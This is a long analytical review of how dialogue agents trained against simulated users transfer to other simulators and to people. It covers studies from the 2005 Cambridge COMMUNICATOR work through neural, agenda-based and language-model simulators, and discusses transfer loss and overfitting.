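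Frampton and Lemon's cross-simulator test revealed little because the two simulators were nearly the same. They trained agents with a simulator that predicts the user's next act from the previous three steps of the conversation and tested them with one that uses the previous four, then did the reverse. Both simulators had learned from COMMUNICATOR. The best agents scored 191.0 and 191.3 out of 197, and every agent filled and confirmed every slot. The original systems had averaged 115.3 with real callers. Frampton and Lemon point out that neither simulator could represent a caller whose city the recogniser gets wrong every time, a problem the real systems could face.

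A more realistic simulator can be worse for training. In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman wanted a spoken physics tutor to learn when to give clear feedback and when to hold back, so that students would answer with more certainty. They had data from 130 conversations with 26 students. One simulated student gave answers with each combination of correctness and certainty as often as the real students did after the same question and feedback. Another chose among the four combinations with equal probability.

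Ai and colleagues then tested each resulting policy on the realistic student for 500 conversations. In one configuration, the policy learned from the partly random student raised certainty above the old median in 390 conversations. The policy learned from the realistic student did so in 222, even though it had the advantage of being tested on the simulator it learned from. The policy learned from the partly random student also did better on this measure in the other three configurations, but average certainty was significantly higher with it in only one of the four.

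The likely reason is that about a quarter of the possible states never occurred in the small corpus, so the realistic student rarely led the tutor into them and the tutor had little chance to learn what to do there. Randomness alone did not solve the problem. A third simulated student, which picked any answer to any question, got 90% of the questions wrong and kept the tutor in long sequences of corrections. Policies trained with it did worst on the same measure. Ai and colleagues did not test the policies with new students, so their result concerns simulated success only. Still, it makes the Cambridge conclusion harder to apply, since making a simulator's replies more accurate can narrow the range of situations it produces.

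### The fault that all three simulators shared

At the start of a conversation, when every slot was unknown, the rules allowed the agent 16 moves. It could ask any combination of the four questions or hang up. All three agents learned to ask for everything at once. Averaged over all states, they requested more than 90% of the slots that were still unknown, compared with between 24% and 43% for the handcrafted systems.

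As in the earlier booking example, asking for all the missing information at once saves turns if the number of questions doesn't affect how likely the user is to answer each one, even when the user often fails to answer. Suppose a simulated user answers each question with probability 0.7. Filling the four slots then takes 4/0.7 = 5.7 turns on average if the agent asks one question per turn, and about 2.2 if it asks for everything still missing. Since the agent loses a point every turn, asking one question at a time lowers its score by three or four points per booking.

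Schatzmann and colleagues expected that asking real users so many questions at once would cause more recognition errors, misunderstandings and hang-ups, but none of their simulators represented these effects. The 2006 survey gives the example of a system that asks for the origin, destination, date, time, preferred airline and seat in a single turn, and a simulated caller who supplies all six answers in order. In the survey, Schatzmann and colleagues warn that even the policies from the better simulators succeed partly because of such deficiencies in the simulators, and would likely do much worse with people than their scores suggest.

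The cross-simulator test could not detect that an agent was overloading its user, because such an agent does well with all three simulators. The researchers noticed the overloading only when they counted how often each agent requested and confirmed slots. The same counts also showed that the Bigram-trained agent used implicit confirmation unusually often.

The usual checks of realism had not revealed a problem either. In the companion study, the Levin and Pietquin users supplied requested details about as readily as real callers, and Schatzmann and colleagues judged that the simulators reproduced cooperativeness fairly well. But the dialogue manager in that study, like the systems in the corpus, made at most one request per turn, so the study showed realism only in conversations of that kind. The trained agents asked four questions at once. The corpus had little evidence of how callers would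 respond to that, and nobody had checked whether the simulators' replies were realistic.

### A check against real conversations

Since any simulator could give misleading results, Schatzmann and colleagues also looked for a way to test the policies without one. They could not replay a learned policy on recorded conversations, because the callers had responded to other systems. Instead, they checked whether the recorded conversations went better when the old system happened to act more like the learned policy.

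For each recorded conversation d with n system actions, they calculated

Sim(d) = (1/n) [θ(a₁) + θ(a₂) + … + θ(aₙ)], where θ(a) = 1/(1 + number of actions that the policy rates above a).

θ is 1 if the system did what the learned policy would have done, ½ if it took the policy's second choice, and ⅓ if it took the third. Across all 643 conversations, the correlation between this similarity and the conversation's score under the evaluation rule was 0.28 for the policy trained with the Pietquin simulator, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram. Among the CMU system's 132 conversations alone, it was 0.58 for the Pietquin-trained policy. Two other definitions of similarity also gave positive correlations for all three policies, and the Pietquin-trained policy's was always highest.

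The order of the correlations matches the quality of the simulators, but all three are weak. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores (0.28²), and one of 0.16 for less than 3%. The researchers dismissed the lowest as not significant because it was below 0.195. That threshold is right for about 100 conversations, but for 643 it is roughly 0.08. All three correlations are therefore significant, and the Bigram-trained policy stands out less clearly than the paper suggests.

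Similarity may also correlate with success for reasons unrelated to the policy. According to the companion study, the four systems differed in how well they understood speech. If the system that understood speech best also asked more questions per turn, its conversations would be both more similar to the learned policy and more successful. The separate result for CMU avoids this problem, though how easy a caller is to understand could still affect both similarity and success within one system.

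Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, liked the idea of using existing recordings instead of new trials with people. Pietquin had designed one of the three simulators. The survey's main objection was that the method depends entirely on how similarity is defined, which they thought could be a research topic of its own. They also judged the method unable to assess how well a simulator generalises to new situations.

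That last limit is the most serious. Schatzmann and colleagues hoped the check could show that a policy was not merely exploiting the simulator. But the best-performing policy opens every conversation by asking for all four details, while the handcrafted systems requested fewer than half of the unknown slots. The recordings contain no evidence of how callers would have reacted to this opening, which is the policy's most doubtful behavior. A positive correlation can therefore support only the parts of the policy that resemble what the handcrafted systems did.

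### Noise and uncooperative users

Two years later, Lemon and Liu at Edinburgh University built a deliberately uncooperative simulated user for *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation* (2007). They thought the Cambridge study had concentrated on simulator quality, but they wanted to know which training conditions produce a robust policy when developers can't predict who will call or how well the speech recogniser will work.

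Their cooperative user chose its replies with frequencies taken from COMMUNICATOR. The uncooperative one chose among all possible dialogue acts with equal probability, so it was as likely to stay silent as to supply a detail. Lemon and Liu meant it as one end of a range and did not consider it realistic. They combined each user with a low and a high rate of recognition errors. At the low error rate, a detail the agent had heard but not confirmed was right 80% of the time, and a confirmed detail was always right. The agent had three slots to fill, lost five points per turn, and earned up to 100 depending on how likely its final results were to contain what the user wanted. Each policy trained on about 8,000 conversations and was then tested on 1,000 in every condition.

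| Tested with | Trained: cooperative, low noise | Trained: cooperative, high noise | Trained: uncooperative, low noise | Trained: uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 74.72 | 54.86 | 54.48 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.64 | 50.08 | 21.07 | 25.36 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.67 | 27.84 | 37.62 | 39.37 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 9.99 | 14.40 | 8.93 | 10.22 |

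Training in high noise was at least as good as training in low noise for the same user, even when the test was in low noise. When tested with the cooperative user in low noise, the agent trained with that user in high noise scored 74.72, and the one trained with that user in low noise scored 73.66. The difference is small but significant over 1,000 conversations, although the significance calculation doesn't account for chance variation between training runs. An agent probably has more reason to confirm details when the recogniser is noisy, and this does little harm when the recogniser improves.

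Lemon and Liu also concluded that policies trained with uncooperative users do well with cooperative ones, but not the reverse. Their table supports this only if one compares each agent's own scores with the two users. In low noise, the agent trained with the uncooperative user improves from 37.62 with that user to 54.86 with the cooperative one, and the agent trained with the cooperative user falls from 73.66 to 23.67 with the uncooperative one. Most of the change is because the cooperative user is easier. Transfer loss, which is how far an agent scores below the agent trained with the test user, is 18.8 points for the agent trained with the uncooperative user and 14.0 for the other. In high noise, the agent trained with the uncooperative user has a transfer loss of 24.7 points, while the agent trained with the cooperative user scores 4.2 points higher with the uncooperative user than the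 agent trained for it. The agent trained with the cooperative user in high noise has the best average over all four tests, 41.76.

An uncooperative user of this kind penalizes an agent for counting on an answer, which the three Cambridge simulators did too rarely. But it is as likely to stay silent after one question as after four, so it gives an agent no reason to ask fewer questions at a time.

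## How large were the drops in task-oriented systems from 2018 to 2024?

From 2018 on, researchers repeated the Cambridge test with newer simulators, usually comparing the agenda-based simulator with one learned from data. In most of these studies, agents trained with the agenda-based simulator scored between 15 and 54 percentage points lower with the other simulator. Much of that drop usually occurred because the other simulator was harder for every agent, and the transfer loss was mostly below 10 points. In two studies, however, agents trained with one of the simulators had a transfer loss of more than 50 points.

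### A neural user against an agenda-based user

Kreyssig and colleagues compared their neural simulator, which writes whole sentences, with an agenda-based one. Both simulate a user looking for a restaurant. The researchers trained five agents with each simulator, each from a different random seed, and tested the agents on both simulators for 1,000 conversations. An agent succeeded if it met all of the user's constraints and requests. It earned 20 points for success and lost one per turn, and conversations lasted at most 25 turns. To remove one known difference between the simulators, the researchers made the neural user announce every change of goal, as the agenda-based user does.

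The table gives the average success rates of the five agents after a short and a long training.

| Agents trained with | Training conversations | Tested with agenda-based | Tested with neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based | 1,000 | 98.4% | 42.3% |
| Agenda-based | 4,000 | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural | 1,000 | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Neural | 4,000 | 94.0% | 96.6% |

After 4,000 conversations, the agents trained with the agenda-based simulator succeeded in 99.5% of conversations with that simulator and 45.5% with the neural simulator, a raw drop of 54.0 points. The agents trained with the neural simulator succeeded in 96.6% of their conversations with it, so its greater difficulty explains only 2.9 points of the drop. The other 51.1 points are transfer loss. When the agents trained with the neural simulator were tested with the agenda-based one, their transfer loss was 5.5 points.

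Kreyssig and colleagues also report the best result among the five agents in each test. Of the agents trained with the agenda-based simulator, the best scored 99.9% with that simulator and a different one scored best with the neural simulator, at 71.5%, so the gap between these figures is not the drop of any single agent. The other four agents averaged only 39.0% with the neural simulator. All five had nearly perfect scores with the simulator they were trained on, so a developer who tested only with that simulator could not have identified the agent that transferred best.

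When these agents failed with the neural user, they apparently got stuck, much like the 2005 agent that kept confirming the same detail. An average reward of −7.6 at a success rate of 45.5% means that their conversations with the neural user took about 16.7 turns on average (20 × 0.455 + 7.6), compared with about 6.4 with the agenda-based user. If the successful conversations with the neural user took around seven turns, the failed ones must have lasted almost 25, which was the limit.

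Some of the failures may have come from language understanding rather than the policy. The agenda-based simulator produces dialogue acts, but the neural simulator produces sentences, which a hand-written parser had to turn into acts. Agents trained with the neural simulator could learn to cope with the parser's mistakes. Kreyssig and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed.

### Overfitting with longer training

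The same table contains some of the clearest evidence that an agent can overfit more with more training. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training conversations, the agents trained with the neural simulator improved slightly on it, from 95.4% to 96.6%. On the agenda-based simulator, they fell from 97.3% to 94.0%, and their transfer loss grew from 1.1 to 5.5 points.

The drop on the agenda-based simulator was small, but Kreyssig and colleagues saw it for all five seeds. If longer training were equally likely to raise or lower the score, all five scores would fall about once in 32 times. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to exploit shortcomings of the neural simulator.

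The agents trained with the agenda-based simulator did not show the same pattern, and their scores rose with both users. One possible reason is that they had already adapted to the agenda's rules in the first 1,000 conversations. At that point, they were failing with the neural user more than half the time. The study's two measurements are too few to show when the overfitting began.

### Planning matters more than wording

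A simulator has to plan what the user does next and put it into words, and an agent can overfit to either. Shi and colleagues built their six simulators so that these two parts could vary separately. Three simulators plan with a hand-written agenda, and three learned their planning from a corpus. The simulators word the user's turns with templates, retrieve sentences from real conversations, or generate new ones. One of the corpus-based simulators, called end-to-end, plans and writes with a single network. Each entry in the table is the success rate over 200 conversations.

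| Tested with | Trained: agenda, templates | Trained: agenda, retrieval | Trained: agenda, generation | Trained: corpus, templates | Trained: corpus, retrieval | Trained: corpus, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Agenda, retrieval | 0.540 | 0.900 | 0.785 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Agenda, generation | 0.725 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.355 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
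| Corpus, templates | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.730 |
| Corpus, retrieval | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.935 | 0.630 |
| Corpus, end-to-end | 0.770 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.770 |

Comparing two simulators that both use templates isolates the effect of planning. When tested with the agenda-based simulator, the agent trained with the corpus-based one succeeds in 30.5% of conversations, while the agent trained with the agenda-based one succeeds in 97.5%, so the transfer loss is 67 points. The loss is also 67 points for the two simulators that use retrieval (90.0% versus 23.0%). There is almost no loss in the opposite direction. When tested with the corpus-based simulators, the agenda-trained agents come within half a point of the corpus-trained agent with templates and beat it by four points with retrieval.

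Changes in the simulator's wording cause smaller losses. The three agenda-based simulators share their planning, and the transfer loss among them averages 15 points over the six pairings. The largest loss is 36 points, for the agent trained on templates and tested on retrieved sentences. For the corpus-based simulators, switching between templates and retrieval makes almost no difference.

Most of the failures therefore come from planning, and they affect agents trained with simulated users that rarely asked whether anything else was available. The problem was not visible in these agents' matched results. The agent trained with corpus-based planning and templates has the highest matched score in the table, 0.990. Agents also learned faster with the corpus-based simulators than with the agenda-based ones.

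*GenTUS* (Lin, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) also varied the wording while keeping the planning fixed. It combined the same agenda rules with templates in one simulator and with SC-GPT, a language model that turns dialogue acts into sentences, in another. Agents trained on the template simulator had a success rate of 0.78 there and 0.63 on the SC-GPT simulator. But agents trained on the SC-GPT simulator reached only 0.57 on it, so the transfer loss is −6 points. SC-GPT's omitted and invented details amounted to 5.33% of those it should have expressed, compared with 1.67% for the templates. Lin and colleagues think these errors kept the agents from learning properly.

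This differs from the large wording effect that Shi and colleagues found, probably because the policies received different inputs. Their agents could react to particular words, whereas in the GenTUS study a separate module first converted each sentence into dialogue acts. Unfamiliar wording could then harm the agent only if that module misinterpreted it, and training the policy would not correct the module's errors.

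### Large raw drops with small transfer losses

Lin and colleagues compared GenTUS, one of the neural simulators in the ConvLab-3 table, with the two agenda-based simulators on MultiWOZ, a corpus of conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and other services. They trained agents from five seeds with each simulator and used 2,000 conversations for each pairing.

Agents trained with an agenda-based user simulator that used template-based language succeeded in 78% of conversations with that simulator but only 50% with GenTUS, which Lin and colleagues report as a drop of 28 points. Agents trained with GenTUS succeeded in only 53% of their conversations with it, so training with a different simulator accounts for only 3 of the 28 points. All three groups of agents did best with the template-based simulator, which Lin and colleagues call the easiest setting.

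The ConvLab-3 table from Zhu and colleagues has the same pattern, with large raw drops but no transfer loss above 8 points. They concluded that training with the agenda-based simulator produces an agent that excels only with that simulator. That agent does score lowest with both of the other simulators, but by much less than its raw drops suggest.

*DuetSim* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the trained neural user with two general language models. The first proposes the user's next dialogue act, choosing its intent, topic, slot and value in turn. The second checks the proposal against a list of requirements, such as consistency with the conversation so far, and returns it with feedback if it finds an error. They repeat this until the second accepts a proposal or they reach a maximum number of attempts.

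An agent trained with the agenda-based simulator succeeded in 88% of conversations with that simulator and 41% with DuetSim, a drop of 47 points. The agent trained with DuetSim succeeded in 46% of conversations with DuetSim and 83% with the agenda-based simulator. With either simulator as the test user, the agent trained with the other simulator scored 5 points lower than the agent trained with that one, a difference well within chance for averages over 100 conversations. Luo and colleagues concluded that training with DuetSim greatly improves generalisation, but they compared the 83% with the 41%. Those scores come from different test users, and the agenda-based user is much easier.

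Luo and colleagues attribute DuetSim's difficulty to its more varied behaviour, but it is also difficult because it sometimes fails to communicate its own goal. When they connected their simulators to a dialogue system, the agenda-based user reached its goal in 97% of conversations and the ChatGPT version of DuetSim in 74%. Without checks by DuetSim's second model, the latter fell to 67%. In one published example, the unchecked user asks what food a restaurant serves without ever naming the restaurant. An agent cannot answer correctly unless it asks which restaurant the user means. A difficult simulator is therefore not necessarily realistic, and a large raw drop may partly result from the simulator's own mistakes.

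The small transfer losses also need some caution, because they depend on how well the comparison agent learned. If an agent trained with DuetSim still fails more than half of its matched tests, another agent can come within 5 points of it without being good. The agents trained on templates did better with the SC-GPT simulator than the agents trained for it, so training had not found the best policy. A transfer loss of 3 or 5 points could therefore hide a much larger distance from what a well-trained agent would achieve.

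### Did agents trained with better simulators transfer better?

Schatzmann and colleagues concluded in 2005 that agents trained with a good simulator still do well with a poor one, but not the other way round. The newer tables allow several tests of this rule. *EmoUS* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2023) provides another, which extends GenTUS so that the simulated user also has emotions, such as dissatisfaction when the agent ignores a request.

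Each row of the table below compares the agenda-based simulator with one other simulator. All figures are for success, in percentage points. For Shi and colleagues, the table uses the two simulators with templates.

| Study | Other simulator | Raw drop, agenda-trained agent | Transfer loss, agenda-trained agent on the other simulator | Transfer loss, other agent on the agenda-based simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
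| Kreyssig and colleagues | Neural | 54.0 | 51.1 | 5.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Corpus-based | −1.0 | 0.5 | 67.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2022 | GenTUS | 28 | 3 | 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | TUS | 22 | 8 | 6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GenTUS | 37 | 7 | 4 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2023 | GenTUS | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2023 | EmoUS | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Luo and colleagues | DuetSim | 47 | 5 | 5 |

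The first two rows are strongly one-sided, as the rule predicts, but in opposite directions. In Kreyssig and colleagues' study, agents trained with the agenda-based simulator fail with the corpus-trained neural simulator, while in Shi and colleagues' study, agents trained with a corpus-based simulator fail with the agenda-based one. The rule can hold in both cases only if the better simulator was the neural one in the first study and the agenda-based one in the second. This is possible, and the trials with people in both studies suggest the same.

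However, the answer depends on what counts as a good simulator. Shi and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to rate conversations between each simulator and a rule-based agent. The corpus-based simulator with templates got the highest overall rating of the six, 4.74 out of 5, compared with 4.50 for its agenda-based counterpart. Yet the agent trained with the higher-rated of these two simulators lost 67 points when it moved to the lower-rated one. A simulator can produce conversations that read well and still leave out a kind of request that the agent needs to practise.

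Three studies compared GenTUS with an agenda-based simulator, and their results don't all fit the rule. In 2022, agents trained with GenTUS lost 10 points when tested on the agenda-based user, while agents trained with the agenda-based user lost only 3 when tested on GenTUS. If GenTUS is the better simulator, as its developers concluded, the rule predicts the opposite. In the other two studies, the GenTUS-trained agents lost less than the agenda-trained agents. The same Düsseldorf research group took part in all three studies, but the agenda-based user's wording and the training differed. With 2,000 conversations per pairing, chance variation between conversations alone can shift a difference by about 3 points, and variation between training runs adds to that. The direction of a small asymmetry therefore seems to depend on the set-up at least as much as on which simulator is better.

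The rule thus fits some pairs of simulators well, but it isn't reliable enough to predict results for a new pair. In these studies, the large losses occurred where one simulator exposed agents to situations or language that the other didn't. That can happen whether the simulator follows rules or learns from data.

### From testing agents to ranking simulators

In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues used cross-simulator tests to judge agents and measured the simulators' quality separately. Later researchers used the agents' scores to judge the simulators. Kreyssig and colleagues argue that if an agent does well with every simulator, the one that trained it is probably diverse and realistic. *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking* (2022) describes the test as a way to compare simulators. In that study, the agent trained with the new simulator did well with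 both simulators, while the agent trained with the agenda-based one scored much lower on the new simulator.

In *A Corpus-free State2Seq User Simulator for Task-oriented Dialogue*, Hou, Fang and colleagues (2019) used cross-simulator testing to rank five user simulators. They trained an agent with each simulator, tested every agent on all five, and ranked the simulators by their agents' average success rates. Their State2Seq simulator is a neural network that learns from conversations generated with templates, so it needs no recordings of people. For booking cinema tickets, State2Seq came first with 55.1% and the agenda-based simulator third with 43.8%. The paper reports a 6.36-point improvement over the agenda-based simulator, but these averages differ by 11.3 points. The smaller figure matches State2Seq's lead over the second-place simulator, a variant of State2Seq.

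The agent trained with the agenda-based user scored slightly higher in matched tests during training, averaging 81.4% against 80.0% for the agent trained with State2Seq, but the cross-simulator tests changed this ranking. Hou and colleagues attribute the change to how easily an agent overfits to a rule-based user. In their example, the agenda-based user asks which theatre is available, the agent asks which theatre the user would like, and the two repeat these questions endlessly. The State2Seq user breaks the loop by mentioning that it wants to see the film in Seattle. More varied replies let the agent reach later parts of the conversation in training, but if the user always breaks the loop, the agent could also learn that it doesn't need to change its question.

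State2Seq still came first for restaurant bookings, but its lead over the agenda-based simulator was small, at 52.4% against 50.8%. The variant that had come second for cinema tickets came last, with 30.5%.

Inferring a simulator's quality from such scores means reversing the 2005 rule. Even if good simulators always produced agents that transfer, we could infer a good simulator from an agent that transfers only if poor simulators rarely produced such agents. In the earlier booking example, a simulated user that hung up whenever a turn contained more than one question would be quite unrealistic, but it would teach an agent to ask one question at a time, and that policy scored 16 points with both of the other users. In a real case, the simulated physics students that answered partly at random often produced better policies than the realistic students did, at least in simulation.

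The average also depends on which simulators are in the pool. It weights every simulator equally, and it estimates success with people only if the pool resembles real users. Four of the five simulators in the study by Hou and colleagues were neural, and two of those could barely hold a conversation. When the researchers connected each simulator to a rule-based agent for booking cinema tickets, one of these two reached its goal in 6.3% of conversations and the other never did. An agent can raise its average by adapting to the faults of such simulators, but this would not help any customer.

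Agents are also harder to compare when the table contains only two simulators, as in the studies by Kreyssig and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, because every test uses the simulator that one of the two agents was trained with. The researchers can compare how much each agent's performance drops with the other simulator, but that comparison depends on how well training worked with each simulator. Testing both agents with a third simulator that neither was trained with gives a more direct comparison.

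The EmoUS study includes comparisons of two agents on a simulator that neither trained on. On GenTUS, the EmoUS-trained agent succeeded in 53% of conversations and the agenda-trained agent in 48%, although EmoUS extends GenTUS and may have had an advantage. The agenda-based simulator is a more independent test for comparing EmoUS with GenTUS. The EmoUS-trained agent scored 62% there and the GenTUS-trained agent 60%, a difference that could be chance. Lin and colleagues took their whole table as evidence that EmoUS is the better learning environment, but they did not test any of the agents with people, which they named as a next step.

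## Do agents trained against language-model users fail with other simulators?

When researchers train language-model agents with a simulated user, they usually use a role-playing simulator and test the agents with the same one. In 2026, Suh and colleagues tested such agents with other simulators and found moderate losses. With a fine-tuned simulator, the agent trained with the simplest role-playing simulator scored 72.9 out of 100, while the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. Training with the fine-tuned simulator caused no such loss when the agent was tested with the role-playing one. People who tried the agents preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but they liked the role-play-trained agent no better than the model without this training.

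### One agent and four simulated users

Suh and colleagues varied only the simulator. Every agent started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with about 3 billion parameters, and learned to help with the kinds of requests people made in WildChat, such as rewriting text or turning a website into a PDF.

Three of the four training simulators were versions of the same role-playing simulator. The basic version receives a short summary of what the user wants and makes up all of the user's messages, an approach Suh and colleagues describe as the most popular. The real-opening version starts with a real message from a WildChat user and makes up only the later ones. The persona version also starts with a real message, but draws a new personality for each conversation, so the user may be impatient, type carelessly, or ask for things the agent can't do. The idea for these difficult users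 comes from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), which found that leading tool-using agents do significantly worse with them.

The fourth training simulator, the fine-tuned one, also starts with a real message. It learned to write the later messages from about 269,000 English-language WildChat conversations.

All the agents trained with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent holds five separate conversations about the same request, and two language models, Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, grade them. The algorithm compares each conversation's reward Rᵢ with the rest of its group:

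Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes the agent's replies more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. With the persona simulator, all five conversations in a group have the same persona, so that the agent doesn't lose reward for being paired with an impatient user when its replies are just as good. Each agent trained for about 300 steps of 320 conversations, or nearly 100,000 conversations of up to five turns each.

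### The loss goes in one direction

The table shows the average grade for each pairing, rescaled to 0–100. The untrained agent is the model before any training with a simulator. The last row shows the held-out simulator.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained: basic | Trained: real opening | Trained: persona | Trained: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
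| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The score of the agent trained with the basic simulator drops by 15.6 points when the agent is tested with the fine-tuned simulator. Of this drop, 6.0 points reflect the harder simulated user, because even the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores only 82.5 there. The other 9.6 points are transfer loss. Transfer loss on the fine-tuned simulator is smaller for the agents trained with the real-opening simulator (4.3 points) and the persona simulator (2.2 points).

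The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator has no transfer loss on any of the role-playing simulators. On each one, it outscores the agent trained with that simulator, by 0.2 points on the basic simulator and by 0.7 and 1.0 on the other two. Schatzmann and colleagues reported the same one-sided pattern in 2005.

Matched scores would have been a poor guide to choosing an agent. They are 88.5, 86.8, 83.8 and 82.5, with the agent trained with the basic simulator first and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator last. When all four agents talk to the fine-tuned simulator, the order is exactly reversed. The basic simulator is the easiest user in the table, so its own agent's high matched score is weak evidence of how that agent would do with other users.

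The role-playing simulators differ by one change at a time, so the table also gives a rough idea of which changes help. On the fine-tuned simulator, training with real opening messages recovers 5.3 of the 9.6 points that the basic simulator's agent loses. Adding personas recovers another 2.1, leaving 2.2. Agents trained only with invented openings seem to have trouble with the way people actually begin a conversation. Real openings help less on the held-out simulator, where the agent trained with the basic simulator is 9.8 points behind the agent trained with the fine-tuned one. Real openings recover 1.7 of those points and personas 2.1, leaving a gap of 6.0.

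Suh and colleagues don't explain why the gap left after both changes is almost three times as large on the held-out simulator. The untrained agent scores about the same with both fine-tuned simulators, so the held-out one isn't harder in general. The measured benefit of real openings differs considerably between the two. Suh and colleagues trained the held-out simulator on about 225,000 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, after removing any that also appeared in the first collection. These conversations also come from WildChat, so the test probably still favours the agent trained with the first fine-tuned simulator.

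The 95% confidence intervals in the table are narrow, between ±0.2 and ±0.4, but they only cover variation between conversations. Suh and colleagues trained one agent per simulator from this starting model, so a gap of 2 points could be due to luck in training. Luck is a less likely explanation for a gap of nearly 10 points on two different simulators.

A second set of agents, which started from a model half the size, supports the overall order. Suh and colleagues tested them on WildBench, a benchmark in which the agent reads a recorded conversation and writes the next reply. Other language models check the reply against a list of requirements. The untrained model met 33.5% of the requirements. Training raised this to 36.1% with the basic simulator, 37.8% with the real-opening simulator, 39.1% with the persona simulator and 42.9% with the fine-tuned simulator.

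### Training without a simulated user

An agent can also train on real messages without a simulated user. Suh and colleagues cut recorded WildChat conversations off after a user's message, had the agent write the next reply, and rewarded it for that reply alone. The agent never had to deal with the consequences of its reply, so it had no reason to ask a question that would help only later in the conversation.

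This agent scored 80.9 with both fine-tuned simulators. It beat the best role-play-trained agent, the one trained with personas, by 0.6 points on the first simulator and by 4.1 points on the held-out one. With the three role-playing users, the two agents were within a point of each other. Practice in whole conversations with a role-playing user therefore gave little or no advantage over practice in single replies to real messages, and it led to a lower score on the held-out simulator.

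The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the single-reply agent with all five test users, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. But the two were about equal on WildBench, where the single-reply agent won 49.3% of direct comparisons. WildBench suits the single-reply agent because the test, like that agent's training, consists of writing one reply to a recorded conversation. But the result also means that training with a simulated user was only slightly better than training on plain recordings, even with the best simulator in the study.

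### The gap is wider in longer conversations

Suh and colleagues also compared the rewards of the agents trained with the fine-tuned and real-opening simulators in conversations of different lengths. In tests with the real-opening simulator, both agents' rewards and the gap between them stayed roughly level as conversations got longer. In tests with the fine-tuned simulator, both agents' rewards fell as conversations got longer, but much more steeply for the agent trained with the real-opening simulator.

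One explanation is that mistakes compound. The fine-tuned user might respond to a long draft with "no the other one", and an agent that has only practised with clear follow-ups may guess wrong. The user then has to correct the agent, which has even less practice with that. When a role-playing user politely explains what to change, the agent can recover after every turn.

However, the averages for different lengths come from different conversations. The fine-tuned user can end a conversation once its request is met, while role-playing simulators almost never ended theirs when Suh and colleagues replayed recorded conversations with them. Long conversations with the fine-tuned user may therefore include a larger share of difficult requests or poor first answers. Starting both agents from the same unfinished conversation, several turns in, would separate the effect of length from this selection.

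### A larger role-playing model doesn't help

The role-playing simulators ran on a model with 14 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues tried to improve the persona simulator by running it on two newer and more capable models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Agents trained against the three versions of the persona simulator met between 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 51.1% for the untrained agent. The differences between the three trained agents were not statistically significant.

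Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better agents. Agents trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. In direct comparisons, the agent trained with the largest simulator beat the one trained with the middle simulator 56.8% of the time.

A more capable model probably writes more fluent messages when it plays a user, but fluency doesn't make it more like a person. This fits the finding by Naous and colleagues that better assistants make worse simulated users. Fine-tuning instead trains a model to predict what real users wrote, and larger models do this better. Suh and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each piece of a word. On real user messages, the three fine-tuned simulators had perplexities of 4.85, 4.22 and 4.01,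 from smallest to largest.

These agents were tested on WildBench but not in the cross-simulator test, so the results show that a larger fine-tuned simulator trains a better agent but don't show whether that agent overfits less. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested transfer and found that agents trained with another purpose-built simulator beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine unseen user models.

### Did people notice the difference?

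Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants online to test whether the simulated results carried over to people. Each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about taking up a new language. At every turn, two anonymous agents answered side by side, and the participant picked the better answer and explained the choice. The conversation continued from that answer for at least five turns.

Participants compared three agents: the untrained one, the one trained with the basic simulator, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Each pair had at least 90 participants and 450 decisions. The win rate counts a tie as half a win:

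win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / decisions

The last column of the table shows the first agent's lead over the second in the earlier cross-simulator test with the held-out simulator.

| Comparison | Win rate with people | 95% confidence interval | Lead with held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic-trained over untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% | 11.9 points |
| Fine-tuned-trained over untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% | 21.7 points |
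| Fine-tuned-trained over basic-trained | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% | 9.8 points |

People agreed with the cross-simulator test about which of the two trained agents was better. The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator also won more than half the time at every turn, and its advantage tended to grow later in the conversation, as it had with the fine-tuned simulator.

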